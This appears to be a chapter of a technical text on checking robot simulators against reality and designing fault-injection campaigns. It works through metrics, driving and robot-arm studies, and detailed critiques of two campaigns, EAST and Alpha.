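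Success rates are less sensitive to such errors. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common laboratory set-ups for robot arms. They estimated the masses of most objects from typical densities, which they found with a search engine or by asking GPT-4, rather than weighing them. When they varied the mass of a drinks can, the friction of the gripper and the friction in a cabinet's joints over plausible ranges, the policies' success rates changed by 15% at most, and the simulation still ranked the policies well.

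Simulated images can affect everything that depends on the cameras, including how early the robot detects a person and how close it gets to them. Octo-Base, one of the policies Li and colleagues tested, never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colouring, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one version of the arm recoloured to match the real one. They also put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects. In tests with a cabinet, the ranking of the policies improved only when the background, cabinet and arm all matched the real ones. They suspect that a mixture of realistic and unrealistic parts confuses a policy.

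Delays affect reaction times and stopping distances. Many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, so a slow policy doesn't affect the result. For the warehouse robot, whose components take 350 milliseconds from camera to brakes, a simulation that leaves out the whole delay shows the robot stopping half a metre too early. Letting the simulator run without pauses can cause a different error, because the delays then depend on the test computer. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) connected a pedestrian-warning system for cars to a simulator that sent 25 messages per second. The program running the warning system was too slow and missed about a fifth of the messages. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times, used the most common result, and found that the missed messages did not change it.

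Motors and brakes don't carry out commands perfectly, so errors in modelling them affect braking distance, overshoot and balance. A simulated arm joint typically produces a torque

τ = *p*(*q*\* − *q*) − *d q̇*,

where *q* is the joint's angle, *q*\* is the commanded angle, *q̇* is the speed of rotation, and *p* and *d* set the stiffness and damping. When Li and colleagues copied these two settings from the real controller, the simulated arm strayed from the path of the real one and missed the can. They therefore replayed recorded commands in the simulator and searched for the values of *p* and *d* that brought the simulated path closest to the recorded one. With these values the arm grasped the can.

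People are the hardest part of the scene to simulate. In the tests by Borg and colleagues, a pedestrian crossing the road is defined by a starting position, a direction and a speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. This simulated pedestrian doesn't look up and hesitate, or jump back, so the counts of collisions and near misses can be too high or too low. The runs are still useful for finding situations in which the software fails to detect a person in its path.

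### Simulators that disagree

Two simulators can produce different results for the same test, which means they are not both accurate enough. Borg and colleagues ran their pedestrian tests in two commercial car simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They counted a safety violation when the system failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. Tests in both simulators exposed weaknesses in the system, but the violations differed, as did the movements of the cars and pedestrians. The only conclusion that held in both was that the system was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h.

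In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) had the same steering network drive the same three-bend, 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

Sorokin and colleagues then measured how often this matters, using three lane-keeping systems and a program that searches for roads on which a system fails. When the program used a single simulator, an average of 47% of the failures it found were reproduced across simulators. When it tried each road in two simulators and favoured roads on which both gave the same result, the figure rose to 70%. A related earlier study, *Two is Better Than One* (2023), found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted the failures of a car's digital twin better than either did alone.

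If several simulators reproduce a failure, it is less likely to be a quirk of one of them, but simulators can also share a mistake, for example if none of them models glare. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be real if only that simulator models the cause. Someone searching for bugs can reasonably set such failures aside to save time, but an engineer preparing a safety case should find out why the simulators disagree.

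The same test can pass in one run and fail in another, even in the same simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5% of driving tests were inconsistent, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the causes include varying delays in messages between a robot's programs, varying computing times for its neural network, and random choices in software. The driving study discarded its inconsistent tests, which makes sense for a dataset. When tests are used as evidence about a robot, however, engineers should keep and repeat the inconsistent ones, because a scenario that ends in a collision in one run out of ten is a finding about risk.

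### How engineers validate a simulator

Engineers can check a simulator against reality piece by piece, for example by replaying recorded motor commands, as Li and colleagues did, or by comparing simulated and measured stopping distances. Even if each piece matches well, the whole may not, because the robot's policy reacts to every small difference and the reactions can add up. Engineers therefore also run paired trials, in which the same policies attempt the same tasks in simulation and on the real robot.

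Researchers usually summarise paired trials with one or more of three numbers. Let *R*ᵢ be the real success rate of policy *i*, *S*ᵢ its simulated success rate, and *N* the number of policies. Pearson's correlation,

*r* = Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √[Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² · Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²],

where *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages, is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if there is no linear relation. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order of the policies. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between a policy's real and simulated rank, and there are no ties, it is

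ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / [*N*(*N*² − 1)].

Li and colleagues added the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which measures ranking errors by the difference in real success rate between the misordered policies. Each policy's score is the largest such difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these scores, so lower is better.

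The table gives invented results for four policies.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real violations | Simulated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 24% | 8% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| C | 50% | 45% | 18% | 6% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The average success rate is 50% in reality and 40% in simulation. In percentage points, the products of the deviations add up to 600 − 50 + 0 + 800 = 1,350, and the squared deviations add up to 2,600 for reality and 850 for simulation, so *r* = 1,350/√(2,600 × 850) ≈ 0.91. The simulator swaps B and C in the ranking, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. B and C differ by 10 points in reality, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/4 = 0.05. If the simulator had swapped C and D instead, ρ would still be 0.8, but the MMRV would be 0.20, because C is 40 points better than D in reality.

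Each simulated violation rate is exactly a third of the real one, so all three measures give a perfect result, with *r* and ρ both 1 and the MMRV 0. But if the safety case requires a violation rate of at most 10%, all four policies meet the limit in simulation and only D meets it in reality. Multiplying all the simulated rates by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation, so a correlation can't validate an absolute rate.

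### What paired trials have found

SIMPLER is the usual starting point for comparing simulated and real robot performance. Li and colleagues tested six versions of robot policies on three kinds of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. Real and simulated success had an average correlation of 0.92 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.056. Simulation predicted real success much better than error on recorded demonstrations did, which had a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375 for the same policies.

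The simulation also predicted some effects of changes to the scene. Putting unfamiliar patterns on the table lowered success by 25% on average in reality and by 24% in simulation, while plain new colours lowered it by only 4% in reality and 2% in simulation. Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the simulated arm's colouring, so the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than another policy's. These are strong results, but the six policies ranged from one at the very start of its training to a fully trained one, which makes them easier to tell apart than five good policies would be.

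*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests the harder case by comparing five recent VLAs on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. It changes the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. The table averages the results over these kinds of change.

| Simulator | Pearson's *r* | Spearman's ρ | MMRV |
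|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's correlation is less than half of what Li and colleagues found with other policies, tasks and robots, so a simulator's accuracy isn't fixed. The averages also combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real-robot ranking exactly when the wording changed, but didn't correlate with it when the images changed (ρ = 0). With changed images, the policy it ranked second was the worst on the real robot.

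Briefly training the policies on REALM data raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, probably because the look of the simulated scenes no longer disrupted the policies. This helps with choosing a policy but complicates a safety case, because if the real robot runs the original network, the simulated runs are evidence about a slightly different one. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that generates simulated scenes automatically, reached an average correlation of 0.91 and an MMRV of 0.018 without this training. Under the same conditions, its correlation was more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS, an earlier system.

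A robot can also behave differently in simulation and in reality even when its success rates are similar. *X2Real* (2026) ran a single policy on a range of tasks in a carefully matched simulation and found a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, though the policy seldom succeeded in simulation on three tasks that require precision. It put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real runs and 80% of simulated ones, but in different ways. If a robot moves the spoon along a different path in simulation, the simulated run isn't good evidence about what it might knock over on the real table.

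The same problem appears in driving. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale car with its digital twin, using three lane-keeping networks on a closed track. Steering angles did not differ significantly between the two, but the car's path and the networks' uncertainty did. Degraded camera images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the real car than on the twin. The real car coped better than the twin with adversarial images, which contain changes designed to mislead a network. A tester who relied on the twin would have underestimated the danger from degraded images and overestimated the danger from adversarial ones. The real car couldn't measure its own position in the lane, so another neural network estimated it from the camera images, which adds some error to the comparison of paths.

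### Correct rankings and wrong risks

Most paired trials measure success, but a simulator that predicts success well may still predict harm badly. Peng and colleagues ran three policies on matched tasks in simulation and on a real arm, under normal conditions and with objects recoloured or moved. This gave 12 combinations, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs of each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. Simulation still ranked the policies by safe success correctly in every setting.

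One policy sometimes knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. The simulation therefore revealed a real hazard but gave no useful estimate of how often it would occur.

This result comes from one small comparison, and some of the mismatch may be due to how it was measured. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real runs because the automatic oracle needs exact positions that only the simulator has. Also, no policy broke any rule in the main simulated version of one of the two task families, so violations there couldn't be used to rank the policies. Still, anyone using a simulated violation rate in a safety case should first show that this particular rate matches reality.

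Contact force needs a separate check. The rules in *MANIGUARD* don't limit force, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether the simulated gripper pressed as hard as the real one. To use a simulated force as evidence, engineers would have to press the real robot against a force sensor at several speeds and compare the measured peaks with the simulated ones.

### Video models as simulators

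Some researchers replace the simulated physics with a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes when the robot acts. It generates the next image from the current image and the robot's next action. The policy responds to that image with another action, so the test is closed-loop. Researchers don't have to model the objects by hand or guess their friction, and the images look like the recordings.

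*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes paired trials of such a model. The researchers ran each policy from 20 starting positions per task, in the model and on the real robot, and found strong positive correlations between the two sets of scores on several tasks. Scores were slightly higher in the model. The researchers recommend using it to identify promising policies and argue that the bias matters little for this purpose, because a much better policy will still score higher.

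The error makes the robot look better than it is, which matters more for a safety case. The starting positions also came from the range of situations in the model's training data, so the trials don't show how it handles unusual ones. Dangerous events are rare in most recordings, and a model trained on few collisions may generate a plausible video in which the arm narrowly misses an object it would hit in reality. A model that generates only images provides no contact forces or exact positions, so the oracle has to determine from the images whether the robot touched something and how hard.

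### What regulators ask of a simulation

The most detailed rules on simulated evidence are for road vehicles. Borg and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 21448, now the standard ISO 21448, recommends simulation as one way to test automated driving functions. They advise using more than one simulator. Stocco and colleagues add that several international and American standards require physical tests of the vehicle as well as simulated ones.

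The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles allow manufacturers to submit simulated tests if they also show that the simulation is credible. The rules list five properties to assess. *Capability* is what the simulation can do and the risks of using it. *Accuracy* is how well it reproduces real data, and *correctness* is whether its data and algorithms are sound. *Usability* covers the training of the people who run it and the quality of the process around it. *Fitness for purpose* is whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions the vehicle will drive in. United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving contain the same five properties, and the UN's work on a binding regulation for automated driving systems builds on those guidelines.

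The engineers of a warehouse robot can use the same approach, although none of this applies to their robot. Suppose they want to claim, from 10,000 simulated encounters, that the robot always stops at least half a metre from a person. They could first have the real robot brake for a dummy 50 times, at several speeds and loads, and compare each stopping distance with the simulated one. If the real robot needs up to 12 cm more to stop, they can subtract at least that much from every simulated distance to a person before they check the claim. Statistical methods can also use a few real trials to correct an estimate from many simulated ones.

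The comparison is valid only for the conditions it covered, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence stays valid after a material change to the system. When the warehouse fits new tyres to the robot, the engineers need to repeat the braking tests and update the simulator before they rely on the simulated stopping distances again.

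## How a fault-injection campaign is designed

A *fault-injection campaign* is a planned series of runs in which engineers introduce faults, such as a dead sensor or a late message, and record the effects. The results are hard to interpret unless the records show that each fault took effect and how the robot behaves without it.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people mix up in everyday speech. A *fault* is the cause of an error. An *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* is wrong behaviour visible from outside. A fault is *active* when it causes an error and *dormant* otherwise.

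For example, a cable in the warehouse robot's lidar might have a cracked solder joint. This fault is dormant until the robot drives over a bump and the joint opens. The navigation software then receives no new scans and keeps using the last one, which shows an empty aisle. This outdated picture is the error. A failure occurs if a person steps into the aisle and the robot drives into them. The robot may avoid this failure if it turns a corner first or the joint closes again. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure.

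One part's failure can be a fault for the next part. Laprie calls this link "causation" in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. The missing scans are a failure of the lidar and a faulty input to the navigation software. Engineers can therefore start the chain at any convenient point. To test the navigation software, they can block the scans without cracking the solder. This is much cheaper, but it does not show how often a cracked joint blocks the scans, or whether it garbles them instead.

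### Faults, activations, readouts and measures

Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed testing fault-tolerant computers by injecting physical faults into a prototype. Their way of describing a campaign, which Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) set out in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, has four parts:

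- Faults (*F*): what the engineers inject.
- Activations (*A*): what the system is doing at the time, also known as the workload.
- Readouts (*R*): what the engineers record.
- Measures (*M*): what they calculate from the records.

For the warehouse robot, *F* could be 30 lidar dropouts lasting from 0.1 to 3 seconds, and *A* could be 40 delivery routes, some with people in the aisles. Running every dropout on every route takes 1,200 experiments. *R* would include the scans, the robot's position and its brake commands, and *M* might be the share of dropouts after which the robot stopped in time. The routes matter as much as the dropouts, because a robot that ignored the dropouts would still pass every test if all 40 routes ran through empty aisles.

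The 1993 paper uses a graph to classify experiments. An injected fault either stays dormant or becomes an error. If it becomes an error, the system either detects it or misses it, and the run ends in correct service or in failure. Some errors seem to disappear without being detected. These cases are hard to diagnose because the error may still be hidden somewhere, or a mechanism that nobody was observing may have removed it.

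The paper also gives a rule for fail-safe systems, under which a run passes if the fault never became active or the system signalled an error. By this rule, a campaign in which every fault stayed dormant would get a perfect score. Arlat and colleagues treat runs with dormant faults as "non-significant" when assessing how well the system handles errors.

Engineers also have to choose how long to record each run. If the robot hasn't reacted to a dropout when the recording ends, they can't tell whether it would have reacted a second later or never. The paper's basic estimate counts these runs as unhandled, so it tends to underestimate how often the robot handles dropouts. A short recording can also make the robot look safer than it is, because it misses any collision that happens after it ends.

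### Injection points around the control loop

Engineers can inject faults at every stage between a robot's sensors and its motors, either in software or by interfering with the hardware. The table gives an example of each.

| Point in the loop | In software | In hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Add noise to a lidar scan | Smear the lens |
| Messages | Corrupt, delay or withhold a message | Disconnect a network cable |
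| Computation | Change a value in memory | Force a voltage onto a chip's pin |
| Instructions | Swap two object names | Speak the command over loud noise |
| Actuators | Override the gripper command | Oil the object that the robot must grasp |
| Timing | Hold a command in a queue | Slow the processor |

Sensor faults are easy to vary in strength. Pasch and colleagues placed a small program between a simulated lidar and the robot's software. The program added random noise to each scan and deleted a random share of the points. Eight levels of each fault gave 64 combinations. The robot's error in estimating its own position grew as the faults got stronger.

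Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana (2025), in *ROS Help Desk*, tested an assistant that diagnoses robot errors. They used a similar program to corrupt, delay or drop camera and lidar messages on a simulated robot, and another script to kill whole programs, imitating crashes. The assistant identified every type of injected fault. An older assistant, which responded only when asked, recognised only the corrupted data. It did so by detecting repeated values. Because subtler corruption would take more analysis to detect, as the researchers warn, crude faults can make an error detector look better than it is.

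Engineers have been injecting faults in computation longer than any other kind. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes probes that change the current at a chip's pins, and sockets that sit between the chip and its circuit board and alter the signals. Heavy-ion radiation reaches places inside the chip that probes can't, but engineers can't control exactly when or where it strikes. A tool from Chalmers University of Technology exposes one of two processors to radiation in a vacuum chamber and uses the other as a reference to detect flipped bits.

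Software injection needs no special equipment. The injector overwrites a value in memory or in a processor register when a timer runs out, or when the program reaches a chosen instruction. It can't reach hardware that software can't access, and its extra code may disturb the program. The choice of technique also affects which defences the campaign tests. Hsueh and colleagues report a comparison in which faults at the pins were better at triggering the error detection outside the processor, while radiation and electromagnetic interference were better at triggering the checks in software.

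For robots that follow written instructions, testers can also inject faults into the text, since deleting or swapping a word can send the arm to the wrong object. They can also change the surroundings by moving an object or making it slippery. These changes still count as faults under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, which includes causes outside the system.

### A campaign on two robot policies

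In *EAST*, for example, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected eight kinds of fault into a simulated two-armed robot. The robot had six tasks, including passing a block from one hand to the other, hammering a block and opening a microwave. Two learned policies controlled it. ACT uses camera images and joint positions, and RDT also takes a written instruction.

The two instruction faults apply only to RDT, and the handover fault applies only to the handover task. The other five faults apply to both policies on all six tasks, so there are 5 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 2 = 74 combinations of task, policy and fault.

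A generator proposes specific faults and checks them before any test runs. For example, an object it moves must still rest stably, and an instruction it changes must still describe a task. The generator then fixes the list of tests, their order and their random seeds, so nobody can adjust later tests in response to earlier results. In a separate comparison on 480 proposed tests, removing the check on fault settings lowered the share of valid tests from 81% to 61%.

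Each test must then pass several stages. First, the records must show that the requested fault became a *realised fault*, meaning it took effect on the intended target. For a changed instruction, the evidence is the text that the policy received. For a delayed arm, it is the times when commands entered and left a queue. If this evidence is missing, the run is invalid, and Tian and colleagues don't count it as a pass. Older tools had similar checks. Hsueh and colleagues describe Messaline, which has a device at each injection point to sense whether the fault became active. RIFLE, another pin-level injector, can detect whether a fault produced an error.

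The next stage is *exposure*, meaning that the policy encountered the condition being tested. For example, a fault might make one hand let go of the block too early during a handover. If the robot drops the block before the handover, the test hasn't shown how it copes with an early release. A test oracle decides whether the run broke a safety requirement only after this stage. A separate check decides whether the robot completed the task.

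In the first experiment, Tian and colleagues ran each fault 200 times. All 1,600 runs were valid. The policy was exposed to the challenge in 1,230 of them and broke a safety requirement in 699.

| Injected fault | Runs | Exposed | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the target in the camera image | 200 | 150 | 85 |
| Delete the target from the instruction | 200 | 166 | 67 |
| Swap roles in the instruction | 200 | 166 | 67 |
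| Move an object | 200 | 116 | 68 |
| Change an object's friction | 200 | 166 | 68 |
| Override the gripper command | 200 | 103 | 76 |
| Delay one arm | 200 | 163 | 68 |
| Change the release timing in a handover | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,230 | 699 |

Violations occurred in 44% of the valid runs and 57% of the exposed ones. The second figure better reflects how well the policies cope with a challenge once they meet it. All 370 unexposed runs were ordinary task failures, so the policies often avoided a challenge only because they failed at something else.

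The overall violation rate also depends on the number of runs per fault. The handover fault applies to only two of the 74 combinations but accounts for an eighth of the runs and 29% of the violations. Without it, the rate is 499 out of 1,400, or 36%.

Even the number of exposed runs is uncertain, because two tables in *EAST* appear to define exposure differently. The earlier table lists 84 unexposed runs with a moved object in the first experiment. The later table pools the records of three experiments, including the first, and lists 200 unexposed runs for every fault. Each fault also had 200 fault-free control runs. If those are the unexposed runs, every run with a real fault was exposed, including the 84 that the earlier table lists as unexposed.

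In another experiment, Tian and colleagues compared several ways of choosing faults, allowing 600 tests for each. *EAST*'s own method produced 515 valid runs, of which 392 were exposed and 182 broke a safety requirement. The robot still completed the task in 82 of those 182 runs. These unsafe successes make up 16% of the valid runs.

In one unsafe success, the injected fault changed the instruction from placing a container on a plate to "place the plate on the container". The records show that RDT received the changed text, but the robot still put the container on the plate. Earlier in the run, the oracle had recorded a release with the container more than 5 cm to the side of the plate's centre, or more than 3 cm too high or low. This bad release is at position 1 in the log and the completed task is at position 121, so the release happened at or near the start of the run. It isn't clear that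 the swapped words had anything to do with it.

### What the fault-free runs could show

To find out whether a fault caused a violation, researchers usually run the same test without the fault. Tian and colleagues used two kinds of control. In the first experiment, each of the 1,600 faulty runs had a matching *no-op* run, in which the injection made no effective change. These runs can show whether the injection software itself disturbs the robot. In the equal-budget experiment, they also made 600 clean runs with no *EAST* fault. They report no safety failures in either set of control runs.

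These zeros don't show that the policies behave safely without faults. *EAST* counts a run as a safety failure only if the policy was exposed to the challenge, which requires a realised fault. Clean runs have no such fault, so they can't count as safety failures even if the robot drops the block or hits the table. The formula for unsafe success doesn't mention exposure, so the clean runs' zero for that measure could in principle be a real observation. But Tian and colleagues don't report separately how often fault-free behaviour met the criteria for a violation.

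There are reasons to doubt that the true rate is zero. The capable policies that Fan and colleagues tested often broke rules without any injected fault, although the rules and tasks were different. *EAST* also includes 600 runs in which the simulator randomly varied the scene, which also had zero exposures and zero violations.

The results for the individual faults are also suspiciously similar. Deleting a word, swapping two roles, moving an object, changing friction and delaying an arm have little in common, but each led to 67 or 68 violations in 200 runs, possibly because the policies break the rules in about a third of runs on these tasks with or without an injected fault.

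The no-op runs do show that the scoring program doesn't attribute violations to a fault that never took effect, which is a useful check of the program. To measure the effect of the faults, the researchers would have to apply the same violation rules to every run and compare faulted and fault-free runs with the same seeds. The published results are consistent with both a small effect and a large one. If 200 runs with an arm delay have 68 violations and the matching fault-free runs have 60, the delay adds four percentage points. If the fault-free runs have only four, it adds 32 points.

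### What a replay proves

A *replay* repeats a run from its saved settings. In the first experiment, all 1,600 exact replays reproduced the safety-relevant behaviour of the original run, so an engineer can recreate a violation to investigate it. A replay matches the original if the recorded events and outcomes are the same, even if some movements differ.

Tian and colleagues also chose eight varied cases and repeated each one ten times, changing the policy's random seed but keeping the scene the same. All 80 replays matched, so these eight results didn't depend on the seed. But the cases are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often violations recur in general.

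A replay can't show that the fault caused the violation, because it also repeats everything else in the run. For the container on the plate, the most informative replay would restore the original instruction while keeping all the seeds and applying the same placement rule. If the bad release still happened, the swapped words did not cause it.

### Design errors that a careful report reveals

*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) describes a smaller campaign in enough detail for readers to find several errors in its design. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. The language model Llama-3 planned the movements in half of the runs, and a short scripted program planned them in the other half. Each planner made 75 runs with matching seeds: ten without faults, fifteen with each of four faults, and five with two faults at once.

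The first fault was sensor lag, in which the planner receives an outdated position for the block. Joy requested lags of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but every run had a lag of 0.5 seconds, because the simulator's buffer of past positions held only half a second of history when the planner read from it.

During that half second, the block dropped 2.5 cm and settled on the table. The gripper opens 8 cm wide, so both planners succeeded in all 15 runs. If the report had given only the requested values, readers would have concluded that the robot tolerates a lag of 1.5 seconds. Even the half-second result applies only to a block about to come to rest, because a moving object could be far from its recorded position after the same delay.

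The second fault made the gripper lose the block. An earlier version of the program randomly determined whether the block slipped at each step of the simulation, which ran at 240 steps per second. With a 27% chance of slipping at each step, the chance of holding on for ten steps is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. The block was therefore almost certain to slip within a twentieth of a second, whatever the setting. Joy noticed this and changed the program so that the random draw happened once per lift.

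The blocks then slipped in two of the five runs at the low setting, three of five at the medium setting and four of five at the high setting. The report lists the slip probabilities as 27%, 52.5% and 86.5%, but its formula gives 38%, 66% and 95%. Five runs per setting are too few to tell which set of numbers the program used.

The third fault shifted the arm's target out of reach, and neither planner ever completed the task under it. Within each setting, all five runs had the same block position, planner and physics, so the block ended up equally far from its goal each time, and the five runs gave no more information about the robot than one would have.

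The fourth fault, which corrupted the planner's output, affected only the language model. It corrupted the text in which the language model wrote its plan, but the scripted planner passed its plan on without using text. The scripted planner succeeded in all 15 runs with this fault, and the language model failed in all 15. In the campaign's main comparison, the scripted planner succeeded in 48 of 75 runs and the language model in 33. That difference is far too large to be chance, but it comes entirely from the fourth fault. In the other 60 pairs of runs, both planners succeeded in the same 33 pairs.

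Joy explains this openly and concludes that the difference reflects how fragile the text format is, not poor reasoning by the model. It would still have been better to exclude the scripted planner's 15 runs from the comparison, or to have both planners write their plans as text. The corruption also seems to have been more frequent than intended. At the lowest setting, the formula gives a 46% chance of corruption, so the chance of five corrupted plans in five runs would be only about 2%.

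The language model's 15 failures were also harmless. Each time, a checking program rejected the corrupted plan and the arm stayed still, so these runs count as safe failures. If the campaign had measured only success, this protective behaviour would have looked like a weakness.

Joy's safety monitor counted a contact as a violent collision only if its force was above 3,000 newtons, because an ordinary grasp in the simulator produced 2,000 to 2,600 newtons and a lower threshold might have flagged normal work. But much smaller forces can hurt a person. The threshold is 15 times the 200-newton limit that Fan and colleagues used, so the absence of a violent collision in *Alpha* is no evidence that the arm would be safe near people. Grasping forces this high are also a reason to check the simulator's contact model before using any of its forces as evidence.

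The monitor checks the scene 240 times a second, so half a second of contact could count as 120 separate violations. To avoid this, it groups violations into one incident until 15 steps have passed without a violation. When the fault put the target out of reach, the two planners had identical success rates, but the monitor recorded incidents at all three settings for the language model and only at the highest setting for the scripted planner.

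### Do the injected faults resemble real ones?

A campaign that avoids all these errors can still inject faults unlike those that occur in use. *Representativeness* is how closely the two match in kind and frequency.

Software bugs are particularly hard to imitate. *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection* (Madeira, Costa and Vieira, 2000) compared real bugs with the faults that a tool called Xception could inject by changing values in a running computer. About 44% of the real bugs could not be reproduced this way. For example, changing one value can't imitate a missing safety check or a badly chosen algorithm, which may affect the program in many places.

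Another approach is to edit the program to include the kinds of mistakes that programmers make. Many of these artificial bugs are too obvious to represent the bugs in released software, which are mostly ones that testing missed. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010), in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, put more than 40,000 bugs into a database system and found that 15% would not realistically have escaped testing.

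The problem can be much worse. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) describes more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems. Up to 72% of the injected bugs were unrepresentative because the regression tests that developers rerun after each change consistently detected them. The share varied with the bugs' location in the program, and the researchers trained a classifier to filter out the unrepresentative ones. Without such a filter, a campaign on the warehouse robot might spend most of its runs on bugs that crash the navigation software at start-up. It would then test the restart procedure thoroughly but show little about bugs that appear only when two people cross in front of the robot.

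*Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) argues that comparing the errors that faults produce is more practical than comparing the faults themselves. If a cracked solder joint and a blocked message both leave the navigation software with the same outdated scan, either one is a fair test of that software. Engineers can check whether the errors match by damaging a few real cables and comparing the logs with those from blocked messages.

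A campaign's overall rate depends on how often it injects each type of fault. Suppose the warehouse robot stops safely after 99% of lidar dropouts and 50% of message delays. A campaign with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 74.5%. If nine out of ten faults in the real warehouse are delays and the rest are dropouts, the true rate is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 50% ≈ 55%. Arlat and colleagues therefore recommended in 1993 that engineers draw both the faults and the workloads at random from those they expect in operation.

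The literature supports the kinds of fault that *EAST* injects, but doesn't show how often they occur. Tian and colleagues collected 107 reports of hazards and failures from 15 papers, kept the 81 that described a safety consequence or a checkable safety condition, and had two experts review how these related to the eight faults. Papers don't record how often a robot in service receives an instruction with two roles swapped, so the 44% violation rate is not an estimate of risk in use. For a robot already in service, maintenance logs would be a better guide to fault frequency.

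### One fault at a time or several

Each test in *EAST* contains a single fault. This makes a violation easier to trace, but the tests can't reveal hazards that need two faults together. The warehouse robot may handle a lidar dropout by relying on its camera, and handle camera glare by relying on its lidar. It would pass both tests and could still hit someone if the lidar dropped out during glare. Some of the drone bugs that Timperley and colleagues studied also needed several events at once to trigger them.

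The number of fault combinations grows quickly. With *n* kinds of fault there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for 8 faults and 1,225 for 50, and varying the strength or timing adds more cases. Hardware injectors have long been able to produce multiple faults, and Messaline can inject at up to 32 points at once, but no campaign can try every combination. It makes sense to start with the safety argument. If it relies on one sensor to back up another, engineers should test both failing together, especially if the two share a power supply or a processor.

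Tests that combine faults also need faults that each affect performance on their own. *Alpha* combined sensor lag with a slipping gripper, and both planners succeeded in two of five runs, the same as with the slip alone at the same setting. Since the lag was harmless in this task, the result doesn't show whether the two faults can make each other worse.

### Random or guided selection

*EAST* compared its method with two simpler ones, using an equal budget for each. The random method drew from the valid faults without trying to cover every combination. The rule-based method always took the first fault that applied, with a typical setting. A *failure signature* summarizes the safety-relevant events in a run, so two violations that happen in the same way count as one.

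| Method | Valid runs | Violations | Combinations tried, of 74 | Distinct failure signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EAST* | 515 | 182 | 74 | 27 |
| Random | 546 | 197 | 59–63 | 39 |
| Rule-based | 600 | 248 | 12 | 8 |

The rule-based method found the most violations but the fewest kinds of violation. This is a good reason not to judge a campaign by its number of failures, which a tester can raise by repeating a test that is known to fail. *EAST* was the only method to try all 74 combinations in each of its five repetitions, although it got valid results for only 63. The gripper-command override was the only fault with invalid runs in the pooled records.

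Random selection found 39 distinct failures, while *EAST*, which covers every listed combination of task, policy and fault, found 27 with almost the same violation rate. Random selection may have tried more varied settings within each combination, but the results don't show whether it did. It was the better choice here for a developer looking for new problems. *EAST* is more useful to someone who has to show that every listed combination was tested.

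A guided campaign can also use earlier results to choose the next fault, which *EAST* deliberately avoids. Some self-driving car researchers, for example, use a Bayesian model to predict which faults are likely to cause a crash. This can save many runs, but the share of guided runs that end in a crash doesn't estimate how often faults cause crashes in use, because the faults are chosen to find the worst cases.

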